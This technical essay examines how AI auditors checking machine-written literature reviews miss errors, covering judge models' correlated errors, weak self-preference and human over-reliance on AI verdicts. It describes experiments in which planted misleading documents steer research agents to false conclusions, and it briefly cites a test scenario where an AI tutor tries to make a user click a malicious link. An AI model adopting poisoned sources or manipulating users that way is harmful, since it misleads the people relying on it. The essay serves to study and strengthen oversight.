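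| Study | Question put to the models | ρ | Errors missed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Does one short text entail another? | 0.33–0.39 | 9–10 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, text outputs | Is this claim true? | 0.25 | 7–8 |
| Peng and colleagues | Does this report meet the requirement? | about 0.2 | 6–7 |
| Independent errors | | 0 | 3 |

The figures from Kohli and from Peng and colleagues also count cases where judges wrongly rejected something, so they fit the formula less exactly. Every row still implies at least twice as many missed errors as we would expect if mistakes were independent.

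### Whether models favour their own work

Several studies have reported that judge models rate their own answers higher than they deserve, an effect called *self-preference*. If this were the main cause of shared errors, replacing the judge with any other model would largely fix them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the reported effect has a different cause.

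The earlier experiments measured how often a judge chose its own answer over a better one from another model. But a judge that gave a bad answer may not understand the question well enough to recognise a good one. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four of these experiments with a control. They replaced the judge's bad answer with a different model's bad answer to the same question, and asked the judge to choose again.

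The judges were nearly as likely to choose the substitute as their own worse answer. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, 4.9 percentage points more often than it chose the substitute. Across the experiments, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. After accounting for that uncertainty, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

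This suggests that models have little bias toward text just because they wrote it, so hiding who wrote a synthesis would not help an audit much. But an auditor that can't judge a difficult claim will miss an error in it, with or without such a bias.

Jin and colleagues had six models each judge wrong answers from all six, with the author's identity hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. At those ratios, a judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

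These two results may be compatible, because a model's own errors all come from questions it couldn't answer, while other models' errors include some on questions it could. Jin and colleagues also asked the models to answer again without seeing the original wrong answer, and in 79% of cases the models repeated the error or gave a compatible one. That looks more like a repeated mistake than favouritism. So an auditor may not become more independent just by working out its own answer before reading the generator's.

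Some self-preference may remain in particular settings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge tested ranked its own medical answers higher than other judges did, though the size of the effect varied. The choice of measure also mattered, as a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. These rankings compare whole answers, so they are weak evidence about whether a judge will accept a particular false claim.

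### When both models read the same flawed source

Two models that reason perfectly can still share an error if they rely on the same flawed evidence. Suppose a trial reports that naps improved memory, but the researchers accidentally swapped the two groups' results. The generator cites the trial accurately, and the auditor opens it and correctly finds that it supports the claim.

This false claim would be in addition to the 30 misstatements in the running example, and the formula's ρ doesn't account for it. Replacing the auditor with a completely different model wouldn't help as long as both models relied on the same paper. Studies missing from an index cause the same problem when both models search that index.

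#### One misleading document

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how research agents react to a misleading source. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They added these documents to the pool the agents could search, without publishing them on the web. The main tests used two open-source research systems, each with three different models.

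Agents adopted the false conclusion in none of their reports when the pool contained no misleading documents, and in an average of 54.7% when it contained one. Adding more raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. With three documents, the rate was highest when they looked like papers (61.0%) and lowest when they looked like social media posts (37.5%). This is a bad sign for literature reviews, because nearly all their sources look like papers.

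Timing had an even larger effect. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared before the research began, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Agents that saw the documents earlier may have then found evidence that led them to drop the false conclusion.

Before these tests, five models with web search examined each document separately, and Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The unanimous classifications are therefore not an independent measure of the models' ability. But three of the five models later ran the research agents, so a model could classify a document as misleading when asked to check it and still adopt its conclusion when it encountered the document during a research task.

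Zhu and colleagues also tried something close to an audit, in which a second agent running on the same model checked and revised one of the systems' reports claim by claim. The false conclusion appeared in 60% to 76% of reports before the revision, depending on the model, and in 20% to 58% afterward. The second agent searched the same pool of documents as the first, so it could find the misleading ones again and treat them as confirmation.

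#### Summaries and underlying records

*DRNOISE* (2026) used tasks in which the correct answer was always available but took some work to find. One task asked which supplier had a valid safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the answer, Brindle Components, but no single document stated it. *DRNOISE* then added a short trade article that named a different supplier, Orison Fabrication.

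Adding one document containing a false answer to each task lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. In most of the new errors, the model gave that false answer.

In a detailed analysis of GPT-5.4, every run with the false document also retrieved at least one truthful record. But the agent searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Sometimes it gave the false answer even after retrieving records that contradicted that answer.

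The researchers then tried several changes to see what would help GPT-5.4:

| Change | Correct answers with the false document present (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against records | 64–67 |
| One set of records replaced with a document that states the correct answer | 63 |
| All the records supplied directly, with no searching | 91 |

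The more specific instructions may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers wrote them knowing what kind of document they had added. The last row is more useful for designing an auditor. GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when given all the evidence, so most of its failures came from stopping the search too early or relying on the summary.

#### What this means for auditors

Both experiments suggest that an auditor should check important sources as well as the claims that cite them. For each source that a main conclusion depends on, it could check separately whether other evidence supports or contradicts that source. For the nap synthesis, the auditor would search for other trials, corrections and retractions before accepting the cited trial's result. It should search outside the generator's document collection, because otherwise it may only find the same misleading evidence.

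The auditor should also prefer original evidence to summaries. If the synthesis cites a review article for the claim that naps improve memory, the auditor could collect the trials behind that claim and compare their results. *DRNOISE* suggests that software should fetch these documents and give them to the model together, because a general instruction to "verify the evidence" lets the model stop as soon as it finds a direct answer.

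Real flawed papers will often be harder to detect than the ones in these experiments. The false conclusions Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments contradicted authoritative sources or described things that didn't exist, and the *DRNOISE* records always contained the correct answer. If the trial with the swapped groups is the only one on its question, the auditor may have nothing to compare it with. It can then report only that the conclusion rests on a single study, and finding the mistake would require the trial's original data.

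## Making the auditor's mistakes more independent

### Choosing a different model family

An obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use an auditor from a different model family, such as a Claude model to check a GPT model's synthesis. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on their 15 open models by comparing same-family pairs with different-family pairs. They read the models' internal activity with two kinds of probe. A *mass-mean* probe compares the activity for each claim with the averages for true and false claims, and a *logistic* probe uses regression to fit a line between true and false claims.

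| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated between models from different families, but the rate of shared error hardly changed. Changing families reduces only the correlated part of shared error, which was about half of the total here. The rest is the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent, which depends only on how often each model is wrong.

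The comparison was slightly biased against cross-family pairs, because two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Excluding them lowered the correlated part from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims with mass-mean probes and from 4.6% to 4.3% with logistic probes, and slightly raised the independent part. So the gain was about one percentage point at most, which is small compared with the differences between individual pairs.

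The running example shows how accuracy can outweigh diversity. The generator accepts 20% of the false claims it considers, and 30 of them end up in the synthesis:

| Auditor | False claims it accepts | ρ | Errors it misses, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.3 | 8 |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.2 | 7 |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.2 | 9 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.3 | 5 |

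The last row may be too optimistic, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. But that auditor's correlation with the generator would have to rise to 0.39 for the auditor to miss as many errors as the equally accurate one from another family.

Model family is also a poor guide to how similar two models' mistakes are. In the HELM data that Kim and colleagues analysed, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while making one of them a standard deviation more accurate raised it by 5.5 points. Among the nine judges that Kohli tested, the correlation between errors was only 0.047 higher within families than across them. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60; the least correlated pair had 0.16. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models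 that answer questions about images, found a larger family effect (0.67 within families and 0.53 across them), but its 17 models were still equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

The best evidence for using an auditor from a different model family comes from Lu and colleagues, who had models verify answers written by other models. Verification improved accuracy most when the verifier came from a different family. More accurate verifiers wrongly accepted more answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. This result may be more relevant to auditing than Gorbett and colleagues' result, because an auditor also reads another model's work, whereas their models separately judged a fixed set of claims. But Lu and colleagues' tasks were mostly mathematics, logic and general knowledge, with no source to consult. A reasonable policy is to prefer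 a different family when two candidates are about equally accurate, but not to sacrifice much accuracy for it.

#### Two reviews of the same text

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used more recent models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples, which were code, tutorials or presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, whereas two Claude reviews found 64.

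The apparent benefit of diversity may only reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 145 errors where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

The mixed pair's mistakes were also far from independent. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. These counts are approximate because software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and could credit a comment just for naming the right line. Claude's results also varied a lot between runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

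In Song's keyword-based count, about 7% of the false positives from other companies' reviewers were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. For the same reason, an auditor that does not look papers up might claim that a recent one was invented.

### What the auditor sees before it judges

In a *blind* audit, the auditor works out its own answer before it sees the generator's. In a *read-first* audit, it starts from the generator's answer and often its reasons. For example, to check the size of the nap study, a blind auditor would find the number of participants in the paper, and software would compare it with the number in the synthesis. A read-first auditor would see "3,000 participants" in the synthesis and decide whether that matches the paper.

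Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, studied how models perform in each role. They took four models' answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with every model also reviewing the other three models' answers. On 1,000 questions set aside for testing, two models did equally well alone but very differently as reviewers of drafts by a model called Haiku-5-5, which had 786 answers right:

| Reviewer | Right when answering alone | Draft errors repaired | Correct drafts spoiled | Right after review |
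|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 made the drafts worse, and a team would have done better to use its blind answers, which it wrote without seeing the drafts. GPT-5.4-mini did better after reading the drafts than on its own. Neither method was best for every drafting model. With drafts from GPT-5.4-nano, the best reviewer that read the drafts first reached 78.0%, while one reviewer's blind answers reached 80.3%.

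The experiment can't isolate the effect of seeing the draft, because the reviewers also saw a justification and the blind answers came from a different prompt. But it shows that a model's own test score is a weak basis for choosing an auditor. Choosing reviewers by their read-first results rather than their own test scores raised accuracy by an average of 2.94 percentage points across the four drafting models, but made no difference in a second test on numerical reports.

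Starting a new session removes the conversation in which the model wrote the text, but this alone may not help much. In an earlier experiment with the same planted errors, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that Claude scored an F1 of 28.6 when reviewing its work in a new session, 27.1 on a single review in the original session, and 21.7 on a second review in the original session. The difference between the new session and the single review was not significant. Song had first reported a clear advantage over the single review also, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run with unreliable records.

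Asking the auditor to reason at length does not make its mistakes more independent either. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason before answering, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

#### The source without the summary

Giving the auditor access to the source matters more than any of these choices. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

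In one example, an assistant read three passages about adding a second floor to a house and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that one stated a price per square foot.

In an experiment on news articles, placing a correct reference summary beside the source removed 82% of the gain in precision that the source had provided. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the summary as errors. A generator's own notes on a paper could do more damage because they may contain the mistake the auditor is supposed to find, though the experiment did not test this. The auditor should therefore work from the paper's text. It may not need the whole text, since the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's detection rate. For a literature review,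 the excerpts should still cover the main results and the participants.

### Checks that do not use a language model

*Grading the Graders* (2026), which ranks verification methods by how much they depend on the model under test, classes another language model's answer as external but not independent. Ordinary software also makes mistakes, but for different reasons than a language model does. A program that searches a paper for a quotation may miss it because the PDF was converted badly, but it won't report a match just because the quotation sounds plausible.

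Software can answer many questions in a literature audit, such as whether a DOI resolves, a quoted sentence appears in the paper, a percentage matches the counts it was calculated from, or a retraction database lists the article. Running these checks first lets the auditing model focus on questions of meaning.

Bui and Mai's third test shows that recalculation can reveal errors even when a model's figures agree. A model had written 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity-demand forecasts in Singapore. In 43 of them, the average error quoted in the report matched the figure from the model's latest calculation. Bui and Mai then recalculated every figure from the original measurements and found that 35 of the 43 matching figures were wrong. In the five reports where the figures differed, both were wrong.

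Some of these errors could be detected without the original data. One calculation gave an average absolute error of −99.36 megawatts, but an absolute error cannot be negative. The correct answer was 40.34. A simple check for negative values would have caught the −99.36, but not the 35.77 that the report quoted.

Recalculation can also miss mistakes. *Grading the Graders* distinguishes a known correct answer from a recomputed one, which confirms only that the computation gives that result. If the software applies the wrong formula, or the nap study's data file has the two groups swapped, repeating the calculation will reproduce the mistake.

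Small entailment models fall between rules and full language models. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, one found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on retrieved text, compared with 91.5% for a language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that paraphrased their sources, it scored 0.522, close to guessing. It might serve as a low-compute extra check on claims that closely follow a source's wording, but most of a literature synthesis is paraphrase. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the small model misses different errors.

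### What agreement between two families shows

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration that updates itself. GPT agents screen abstracts, read papers and extract results, which so far come from 420 papers. An auditor running on Claude Fable 5.1 checked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage:

| Stage | Result of the audit | Reason for disagreements |
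|---|---|---|
| Screening abstracts | 90% agreement | Borderline eligibility |
| Reading full texts | 83% agreement | The auditor could not get the paper |
| Extracting results | No wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size | |

These results are evidence that the GPT agents made few careless mistakes, because Claude would probably have noticed if they had often copied numbers from the wrong row of a table. The results are much weaker evidence that the agents' decisions were correct. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the auditor does not establish accuracy, and that models from different families may make similar errors. They also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but treat this as a sanity check because they were not independent raters.

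The 90% agreement partly reflects the fact that most records were ineligible. The screening agent kept about 16% of 15,495 records. Two agents that each kept 16% at random would agree on 74% of them, so 90% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62. A sample of 30 would also contain only about 25 rejected records. Even if all 25 rejections were correct, the sample could not rule out, at the 95% confidence level, an error rate of 11%, or almost 1,500 wrongly rejected records.

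The 83% figure mainly reflects access to papers, since Claude never disagreed about a paper it could read. The perfect score on extraction is weak for a different reason, which is that Claude was reviewing figures the GPT agent had already supplied. If both models mistook a paper's standard errors for standard deviations, the results would be badly distorted, but the audit would still record full agreement. Claude would have a better chance of noticing the mistake if it extracted the figures without seeing the GPT agent's, but only if it read the table correctly.

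### Measuring the dependence that remains

#### Planted errors

A team can estimate how correlated the two models' mistakes are by testing both on the same planted errors. Suppose the team alters 200 sound claims so that their sources no longer support them, then asks each model separately whether the source supports each claim. The generator accepts 40, the auditor accepts 20, and both accept 11. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept about 4.

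The auditor misses 10% of all the planted errors, but 28% (11 of 40) of those the generator also accepts. The second figure is the better estimate of how often the auditor will miss errors in this generator's work. It may still be too low, because planted errors can be easier to catch than the mistakes a model makes while writing.

#### Blind labels on passed claims

The most direct way to measure how often the auditor shares the first model's mistakes is to have a person check some of the claims that the auditor passed. The reviewer should see each claim and its source, but neither model's verdict. The sample should also include some claims that the auditor flagged, so that the reviewer can't guess that every claim passed.

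In the running example with a correlation of 0.3, the auditor passes 161 claims, of which 8 are wrong. A random sample of 40 would contain about two errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from under 1% to 17%, which is too wide to be useful. With 400 passed claims from several syntheses and 20 errors, the interval would be about 3% to 8%. Checking 400 claims at five minutes each would take 33 hours, so it makes sense as an occasional test of a generator–auditor pair, repeated when either model changes.

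To find errors rather than estimate their number, the team can sample claims that seem more doubtful. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes both accepted by how close the less certain probe was to its threshold. In the tenth of claims closest to the threshold, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. This method requires access to the models' internal activity. A ranked sample also can't replace the random one, because it would make the overall error rate look too high.

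The same study trained a detector to spot shared errors from both models' internal activity. It did no better than a detector that used only the more informative model's activity, which again suggests that accuracy matters more than variety.

#### The consistency floor

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no human labels. They use software to pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and to prompt both models with each statement separately. In one pair, the first statement was that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the second was that it is larger. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. This can be detected without knowing which statement is false. The proportion of pairs where this happens is the *consistency floor*, a minimum for the rate of shared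 error.

Suppose the models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them:

| What both models did | Pairs | Can software detect the shared error? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false statement and the true one | 6 | Yes |
| Accepted the false statement and rejected the true one | 4 | No |

The true rate of shared error is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, both models answered that sixty-one is larger and that it is not smaller. Those answers are wrong but consistent, so software can't distinguish them from two correct answers without an answer key.

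The floor is least informative for the models people would most want to use, because a model that rarely contradicts itself produces few contradictions to count. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% with probes. A floor near zero therefore doesn't show that two models share few errors.

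The pairs also need careful wording, because the guarantee fails if both statements in a pair are true or both are false. For example, "the study found that naps improved memory" and "the study found that naps did not improve memory" are both false if the study never measured memory. A valid opposite of the first statement is "the study did not find that naps improved memory". Gorbett and colleagues could build their pairs from existing datasets, but an auditor would have to write them for each claim.

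Even with well-written pairs, the floor would probably miss the central error in the nap synthesis. If both models treat a result for short sleepers as support for a claim about all older adults, they will accept "the study supports this claim" and reject "the study does not support this claim". Their answers would be consistent, so someone would have to read the study to find the mistake.

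## How human reviewers use an auditor's report

An auditor's report on the claim that daily naps improve memory in older adults might include a flag ("overstated"), a short explanation, a confidence score and a passage quoted from the study. The flag, explanation and score are the auditor's opinion, and the quoted passage is the only part of the report that the reviewer can use to test it.

### Accepting wrong flags and trusting unflagged claims

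A reviewer may change a correct sentence because the auditor wrongly flagged it, or trust a false claim because the auditor didn't flag it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both effects. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one dangerous medicine. Depending on the patient, the software gave correct alerts, wrong alerts or none.

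| Alerts | Dangerous medicines prescribed | Safe medicines wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong (silent on the dangerous medicine, alert on a safe one) | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could open a drug reference from each alert. But the software always made both mistakes for the same patient, so some students may have dealt with the false alert and stopped looking. Dropping a medicine can also feel like the cautious choice, which may have raised the last figure. If a reviewer accepted false flags at that rate, she would change about 11 of the 17 sound claims flagged in the 200-claim example.

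*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of warning labels on AI-generated images, suggests that people who expect a platform to label everything that is false may take a missing label as a sign of truth. An audit report should therefore list the claims that the auditor couldn't check, so that the reviewer doesn't mistake them for claims that passed.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably encouraged the radiologists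 to trust the later ones. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had only briefly used an AI system for literature reviews reported high trust in its summaries without further checking.

### Google DeepMind's fact-verification study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and a model could check facts better together than either could alone. The test used 1,918 sentences from Google Gemini's answers to users. Three trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority judgment served as the correct answer.

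The checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the majority verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

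The human raters were crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. In the first round, 475 of them rated the sentences without the model's help.

The researchers then combined model and human review with *confidence-based routing*. The model's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and people decided the other 280 sentences.

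| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Routing, with unaided people | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people who saw the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The gain from routing depends on how people and the model compare on the cases sent to people:

accuracy with routing = A + s(h − m)

When people decide the cases where the model is unsure, the combined accuracy is A + s(h − m), where A is the model's accuracy on all cases, s is the share sent to people, and h and m are the accuracy of people and the model on that share. The model was right on 87.7% of all sentences. On the 280 sentences sent to people, 14.6% of the total, a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The combined accuracy is therefore 87.7% + 0.146 × 10.8%, or 89.3%. People improved the total even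 though they were less accurate than the model overall, because they did better on the sentences where it was unsure.

The 91.3% is probably higher than a literature review team could expect. It relies on a majority vote among several people, which was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Individually, they were right on 75.1%, so with one reader per sentence the formula gives 89.8%. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. People from earlier rounds could take part in the assisted round, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

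### Why evidence helped and verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task, with separate groups averaging 72 people, to find out what raters should see. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the model's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
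|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is implied by the other two figures in its row. The remaining five groups saw other combinations of quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. They scored slightly, but not significantly, higher than the unaided group.

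*Over-reliance* here means that when the model is wrong, raters do worse than they would have done unaided. It appeared when raters saw an overall verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, caused no statistically significant harm. Raters who saw confidence scores with a verdict over-relied on the verdict even though no score on these sentences was above 62%, which should have warned them.

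A likely reason is that the model's quotes could be useful even when its verdict was wrong. The quotes were copied word for word from web pages, and a rater had to draw her own conclusion from them. The model's reasoning led to its verdict, so when the verdict was wrong, the reasoning gave her an argument for the mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar pattern in a task closer to a literature review. They asked 162 members of the public to check details that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation research. About 30% of the details were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three passages selected by a search program, or a model's explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

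| What people could consult | Time per correct judgment | Wrong details accepted | Right details rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | About 26% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | About 19% | About 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | About 60% | About 2% |

The explanations were unusually misleading because the researchers had told the model to justify every detail, including the wrong ones. An auditor should defend fewer mistakes because it looks for faults. But when it passes a false claim, its explanation will read much like these justifications, and that is a good reason to leave explanations of passed claims out of the report. Passages have limits too, since people judged details that summarised or listed several points most accurately with the full article. Each quote should therefore link to the paper.

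Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use a model's verdict on a claim or do more research, with two evidence documents one click away. They used 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. However, people who had explanations opened less of the evidence. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, an option that a reviewer with a deadline doesn't have.

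By a later round of the DeepMind study, practice had improved raters' unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them quotes no longer raised it. Showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. In a separate test, a bonus for accurate ratings didn't reduce over-reliance.

### A test across several tasks

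In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, web research, long stories, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The model was GPT-5-mini, and 420 crowd workers answered unaided.

The researchers tested routing on 952 questions, leaving out one source on which the model was almost perfect. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, the human majority answer was correct on 49.9%, and the best routing rule reached 69.3%. The rule's gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model is about four questions, too few to distinguish from chance. Perfect routing would have reached only about 78%, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions.

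For the questions on which the model was least confident, 46 other people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 of these questions used for testing, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly, where human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the others, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

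People adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, so they were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The model was right on 38% of these questions, and in only about 43% of the cases where people adopted its suggestion. On the questions it got wrong, about 48% of responses followed a suggestion to a wrong answer. This is lower than the 61.0% adoption rate because the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

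The same study also tested a method in which the model split each question into smaller ones and gave people only those it was unsure about. This helped with web research but failed on every deception question in the test. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model produced ten questions about gardening. An auditor that splits a synthesis into claims may similarly never check whether the overall conclusion follows from them.

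#### Why the results differ

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judging whether a sentence is accurate | Answering questions of many kinds |
| Model's accuracy on low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Unaided people's accuracy on the same items (majority vote) | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Share of all items sent to people | 15% | About 1–7% |
| Gain from routing to unaided people | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
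| Most helpful material shown | Search results and quotes | Two suggested answers with explanations |

The main difference is in the second and third rows. DeepMind's raters were better than the model on the sentences it was unsure about, while the people in the second study found the model's hardest questions about as hard as the model did. With h and m nearly equal in that study, the formula predicts almost no gain.

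The two studies' findings on over-reliance are more alike than their headline results suggest. In both, a model's conclusions helped people mainly when those conclusions were right. By DeepMind's definition, the people who saw two suggestions did not over-rely on them, because they did no worse on questions the model got wrong. But their accuracy on those questions had little room to fall, since it was only 19.3% without help. Xu and colleagues didn't test showing quotes without suggested answers, so their results don't contradict DeepMind's finding about evidence. The studies aren't fully independent, since Rishub Jain helped lead the first and directed the second.

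A support check is more like DeepMind's task, because the reviewer judges one statement against evidence. But scientific claims can be much harder to judge, and neither study tested specialists. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked important and risky claims in AI research reports in their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers had established. A team should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the auditor's low-confidence claims before assuming it helps to route those claims to them.

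### Confident errors that nobody reads

Sending a model's low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers can catch only the errors in those verdicts. DeepMind's model made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences. People reviewed 280 of the sentences, which contained about 111 of the errors. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences where the model's verdict was final. Running a model 50 times measures how consistent its verdicts are, so an error that it makes every time gets full confidence.

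Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on the deception tasks. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 0.81 on a mixed set of questions but about 0.50 on the deception tasks, no better than chance. On one of those tasks, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

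Shared errors make the problem worse in a literature audit. If the software treats agreement between the generator and the auditor as a sign of confidence, every shared error will look certain, and neither model's own confidence score will necessarily be low.

In the 200-claim example with an error correlation of 0.3, the auditor passes 161 claims, of which 8 are wrong. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, a person who checked the 16 least certain of these claims would find about one error. In Gorbett and colleagues' test, the least certain tenth of jointly accepted claims were false 2.3 times as often as the average. At that rate, the reviewer would find about two errors and leave six among the unread claims. Reviewers should therefore also check some passed claims at random, however confident the auditor is.

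### Dividing one day between flags, passed claims and missing studies

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for the 200-claim synthesis, about half the time she would need to check every claim. The auditor has flagged 44 claims, and its own search found 30 studies that the synthesis doesn't cite. The search numbers are invented, and the plan assumes that she judges each claim correctly.

| Task | Work | Time | What she can expect to find |
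|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 44 claims, 5 minutes each | 3 h 40 min | 27 misstatements and 17 false alarms |
| Random sample of passed claims | 20 claims, 5 minutes each | 1 h 40 min | 0.4 misstatements, or 1 if the models' errors correlate at 0.3 |
| Possible missing studies | 30 abstracts at 2 minutes, then 6 papers at 15 minutes | 2 h 30 min | Depends on the search |
| Total | | 7 h 50 min | |

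A reviewer finds misstatements fastest by checking the claims the auditor flagged, at about one every eight minutes. In a sample of the claims the auditor passed, she would find one about every four hours, or every 100 minutes if the models' errors correlate at 0.3. She checks that sample mainly to add to the team's running estimate of the auditor's miss rate.

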